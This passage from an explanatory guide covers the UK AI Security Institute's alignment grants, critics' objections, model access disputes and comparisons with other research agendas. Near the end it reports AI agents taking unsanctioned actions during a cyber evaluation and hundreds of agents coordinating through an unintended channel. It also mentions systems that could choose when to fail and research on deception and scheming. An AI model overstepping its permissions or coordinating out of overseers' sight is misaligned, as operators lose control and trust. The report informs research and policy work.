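The 7.5% success rate is an average over a very mixed group. AISI had invited people who were just beginning to explore the subject, and teams with a strong record and a well-defined problem presumably did better. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. An applicant's country may have affected their chances, but these figures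 don't show whether it did, because AISI has not said how many applications came from each country.

The odds also depended on money added after the launch. AISI started the fund with just over £15 million and later added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average grant was £450,000 if all £27 million went to the 60 projects, and less if some of it paid for computing or administration. At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have covered about 33 projects, or 4% of applicants.

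OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution paid for more of the proposals reviewers had already vetted, and that it did not influence the selection. Grants could be considerably harder to win in a future round without such a contribution.

### Three winning projects

In its announcement, AISI described three of the 60 projects. One is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants to build an AI system that is safe by design. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information.

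Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They are also studying what an AI system should remember. A designer can make an AI system forget something, which is not possible with a human employee, and this might offer a new way to influence its behaviour.

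Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. With current optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, is meant to follow a known probability distribution, so researchers could estimate in advance how likely each kind of solution is. They will test whether this lets them steer training away from misaligned solutions. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which would be useful to companies that only want more capable models.

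In all three projects, the researchers want to build safety into the system, its training or the rules around it, instead of looking for faults in finished models. That fits the originality criterion and the advisers' interest in guarantees. All three also have well-known leaders, which would have helped with the track-record criterion. But AISI picked these examples to show the range of its portfolio, so they are weak evidence about the other 57. An applicant would learn more from the entries in their own field on AISI's published list of all the winners.

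Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board, a connection AISI's announcement doesn't mention. AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, but doesn't say that they choose the winners.

The grants are still hard to judge by their results. Many of the Alignment Project's studies are probably still running. Each team must send AISI a final report, but AISI does not promise in the guidance to publish it. The systemic projects were under way by mid-2025 and were due to last 12 months, so most should have finished. Anyone who wants to know what they found can use AISI's list to look up the researchers and their papers.

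### What is open now

In February 2026 AISI promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August it said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Pages that still mention a summer round are out of date.

AISI gave no reason there. In June, several members of the team that ran the fund had announced they were starting Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. Their departure may have made a second round harder to organise, but this is only a guess from the timing. Resolution plans to concentrate on its own research and has said it may pass money on to other organisations later, so applicants cannot yet turn to it for grants instead.

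HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for AISI, for testing, research and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not mention grants. AISI could spend some of the research money on outsiders, but that is too uncertain to plan a project around.

The same package contains a £25 million "challenge fund" for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. It is part of the National Cyber Shield and is separate from AISI's own challenge fund. AISI does not appear to have opened a new call since August. It will announce new calls on its grants page.

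## What do critics say about its priorities, and how strong are their objections?

When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would study the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The agenda came out three months later, and none of its eleven areas is about discrimination. Critics have also questioned AISI's choice of alignment research, its dependence on AI companies and its lack of legal powers.

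### Harms that AISI leaves to others

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes many of the harms that fall outside AISI's focus. After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, the committee of MPs and peers concluded that AI puts people's rights to equal treatment, privacy and legal redress at risk. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee acknowledged that the government had taken important steps on some other risks, especially to national security.

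The government responds that other bodies should deal with most of these harms. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, such as in a workplace or hospital.

This is a reasonable defence of AISI. Its access to unreleased models would do little to show whether one employer's software treats staff fairly, and an equality regulator knows the law better. The same argument is a weaker defence of the government, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights found the existing law patchy and confused. Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, and developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator.

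Another version of the objection concerns method. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that some researchers think safety depends on where and how people use a system as well as on what the model can do. For example, a diagnostic tool may work less well for patients from minority ethnic groups. A tester who looks only for dangerous abilities would miss this.

Two of the agenda's areas partly meet this objection. The societal resilience team studies how organisations use AI, so it could find out how far managers rely on software that flags workers. The human influence team studies whether AI advice improves people's wellbeing. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing harms AI already causes, such as damage to mental health. AISI's work on advice partly concerns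 these existing harms.

Someone who wants to work on discrimination should still look first to regulators, universities and campaign groups. Within AISI's research areas, the closest project would probably be a study of whether chatbot advice helps some groups less than others.

### The bet on honesty and debate

Some alignment researchers doubt the methods that the AI Security Institute's alignment team chose to start with. The team focused on honesty partly because it is easier to define precisely than other aspects of alignment. It saw asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs about systems whose training has converged, as a compromise between experiments and complete proof. Experiments on today's models may reveal too little about stronger ones, and a complete mathematical proof of how a system will behave may be too hard.

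The team admitted it was far from being able to build a safety case this way. Standard learning theory shows that training will get close to the best solution only if the problem is convex, which roughly means that any solution better than all those near it is also the best overall, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

Even a successful proof would allow a small share of errors. A system that makes one error in 10,000 actions will make about 100 errors in a million actions. If these occur at random, most may be harmless, but a system that chose when to fail could make them when they would do the most damage.

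The team wanted to turn vague ideas, such as systematic human error, into exact definitions. On the forum where the team posted its plans, the commenter who doubted debate objected that almost any human error looks systematic if described in enough detail, so a full definition might be as hard as the whole alignment problem. Researchers would then need ways to build up such ideas gradually or get them from other learned processes, and the commenter thought the plans lacked this work.

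The team replied with a narrower proposal, which would assume that human judges are wrong on some small share of questions, without knowing which ones, and design the debate to detect when that many errors could change the answer. For example, suppose a conclusion depends on a majority of 100 human judgments, of which up to five may be wrong. With a 60 to 40 split, five errors cannot reverse the result, but with a 52 to 48 split they can, so the system should report that it is uncertain. The team conceded that this still requires a big assumption about people. In this example, someone has to justify assuming that at most five judgments are wrong.

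These comments identify real gaps, but one forum thread is poor evidence of what alignment researchers in general think. AISI has been open that its list of questions for outsiders leans towards debate, and the Alignment Project also referred applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

The project's aim to fund neglected areas makes sense when other organisations already pay for the popular ones. The grants were also broader than the list might suggest, since none of the three winning projects AISI described is about debate.

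A researcher who doubts debate can still contribute by testing it. The first experiment on the AI Security Institute team's list tests whether the debate game works with people or current models. Another tests whether the obfuscated arguments that worry theorists occur in practice. A negative result from either could stop others from spending years on the wrong problem.

### Access to models and company money

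AISI needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and in September 2026 it became clear that the White House could also hinder such tests. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI had been unable to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of such tests.

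Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more organisations access to Mythos 5.1.

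The Telegraph then reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was at least a month, because Anthropic was already withholding it by 9 September. The new policy allows American companies to share models with AISI early but does not require them to, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

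Concerns about access go back to at least 2024, when Computer Weekly reported that MPs were worried by claims that AISI could not get access to some developers' models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of a legal power to demand access as one of ten gaps in the UK's rules. It also noted that American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British law might therefore help when a company is reluctant, but it would help much less if the company's own government objected.

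This objection is strong for work that depends on unreleased models, but it hardly affects theory, studies with volunteers or experiments on open-weight models. Applicants for a testing role at AISI could ask at interview what the team was able to do in September 2026.

AISI's independence also matters because AI companies help pay for its grants. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, and OpenAI's later contribution makes up about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. AISI already needs access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to test them, and their funding gives it another reason to stay on good terms with them.

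There is no evidence that company money changed who won a grant, and OpenAI has denied influencing the selection. But the fund let each funder apply its own criteria, so funders could have influenced the selection.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised a related problem in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, also backs the fund. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain at ARIA, which Onwurah called "a clear conflict of interest". The letter doesn't criticise the Alignment Project. Still, researchers whose results could embarrass an AI company should find out which funder would pay for their project, and whether that funder could delay publication.

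### Should AISI have a different role?

Since AISI can no longer count on early access, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to do more work that doesn't require such access. They suggest that it help build up the British firms that test AI systems for customers. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, could become the industry standard and save new firms money. AISI could also help decide what tests critical infrastructure needs, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms able to carry them out.

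Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from a little over £1 billion now. The estimate assumes that the government takes the right measures, so it is a weak basis for a career decision. They also acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit.

Critics warn AISI against becoming a research funder because its technical staff are scarce. Its grant programmes did take staff time, since a sponsor helped each shortlisted team with its application. But the alignment team's plan relies on specialists from other fields, who need funding.

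Cavanaugh and Camilleri's own proposal offers a way round this. They want AISI and ARIA to jointly develop research agendas on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Outsiders could then work on questions that AISI had helped to choose, with money from elsewhere.

The dispute in Parliament is mainly about whether voluntary testing is enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but stressed that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will share models or disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The blogger oliritchie similarly argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but cannot make the developer do so.

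On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government's approach could eventually include legislation, but noted that AISI already received recent models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. That reply became considerably weaker two months later, when AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1.

Breese reported that Narayan later said there was no point in a bill "for the sake of doing a bill". The minister argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, called this an overstatement. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, but the law does not ban the training. In any case, copyright law does not require anyone to test a model for safety.

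More testing would bring its own risks. AI agents took unsanctioned actions during an AISI cyber evaluation, and AISI stopped all related work and investigated. Narayan told Parliament that AISI is now monitoring evaluations in real time and restricting internet access more tightly. The minister added that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at AI companies. If Parliament makes testing compulsory, it will also need to set rules for the testers.

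The critics have a strong case that AISI needs more power behind it, but this does not show that the agenda covers the wrong questions. Their objections also raise questions for people who work on law and policy. For example, the committee found that the government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. A safety case can show that a risk is below a certain level, but someone has to choose that level. The other gaps the committee identified include incident reporting, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, none of which has its own area in the agenda.

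### How the priorities compare with other lists

The same month that AISI published its agenda, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, released *Expert Survey*, a ranking of technical research areas (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). The organisers invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They were encouraged to rate only areas they knew well.

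Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25.

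The table shows the five highest-ranked areas and the closest match for each in the agenda.

| Area in the survey | Score | People who rated it | Closest area in the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge and grow as models get larger | 21.25 | 3 for importance, 4 for tractability | Science of evaluations |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 20.22 | 3 | Dual-use science |
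| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 | Autonomous systems; human influence |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 9 | Control |
| Tests of cyber abilities | 19.13 | 4 | Cyber misuse |

All five have a clear match, which supports AISI's emphasis on evaluations and control. The exact order means little, because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, that area would have dropped to third. The result for oversight of AI agents is the most reliable of the five, with nine ratings.

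The survey gives less support to AISI's theoretical work on alignment, since respondents generally preferred practical evaluation and monitoring. However, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year limit counts against any research that takes longer to produce results.

Respondents also rated eight areas as highly important but too difficult to tackle with $10 million over two years. One is eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows), which is close to AISI's work on honesty. Several others involve protecting AI systems from theft or tampering, for example by securing the supply chain. None of the agenda's areas is devoted to this kind of protection, so a security engineer who relied on the agenda alone could easily overlook an important field.

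The survey cannot settle the argument about discrimination and other social harms, because O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and research on social factors.

A more recent comparison is *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, which sets out what the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences wants to support in 2026. Schmidt Sciences wants research to understand and predict misalignment, improve evaluations and safety methods, and find ways to oversee systems that are more capable than people or that interact with each other. This overlaps heavily with AISI's work on alignment, control and the science of evaluations. Schmidt Sciences also helps fund the Alignment Project, so the overlap is not fully independent support for AISI's choices.

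None of Schmidt Sciences' three aims addresses criminals or hackers misusing AI, a problem that takes up a large part of AISI's work. The two agendas also differ in how they approach debate and similar methods. Schmidt Sciences notes that most research on these methods so far has been theoretical and that models are now capable enough for useful experiments. It wants to know when the methods succeed and when they fail. A researcher with a good experiment on debate could therefore interest both organisations.

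Schmidt Sciences also gives more attention to groups of AI agents than the agenda does. One of its questions is when agents learn to work together to defeat human oversight. Research on interacting agents also ranked consistently high in the survey. The agenda mentions the subject under societal resilience, as a danger to markets, but has no separate area for it.

Events since then suggest that coordination between agents deserved more space in the agenda. In one of the incidents that Narayan reported to Parliament in September 2026, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not intended. The agenda's brief treatment of this kind of coordination is not a good reason for interested researchers to avoid studying it.
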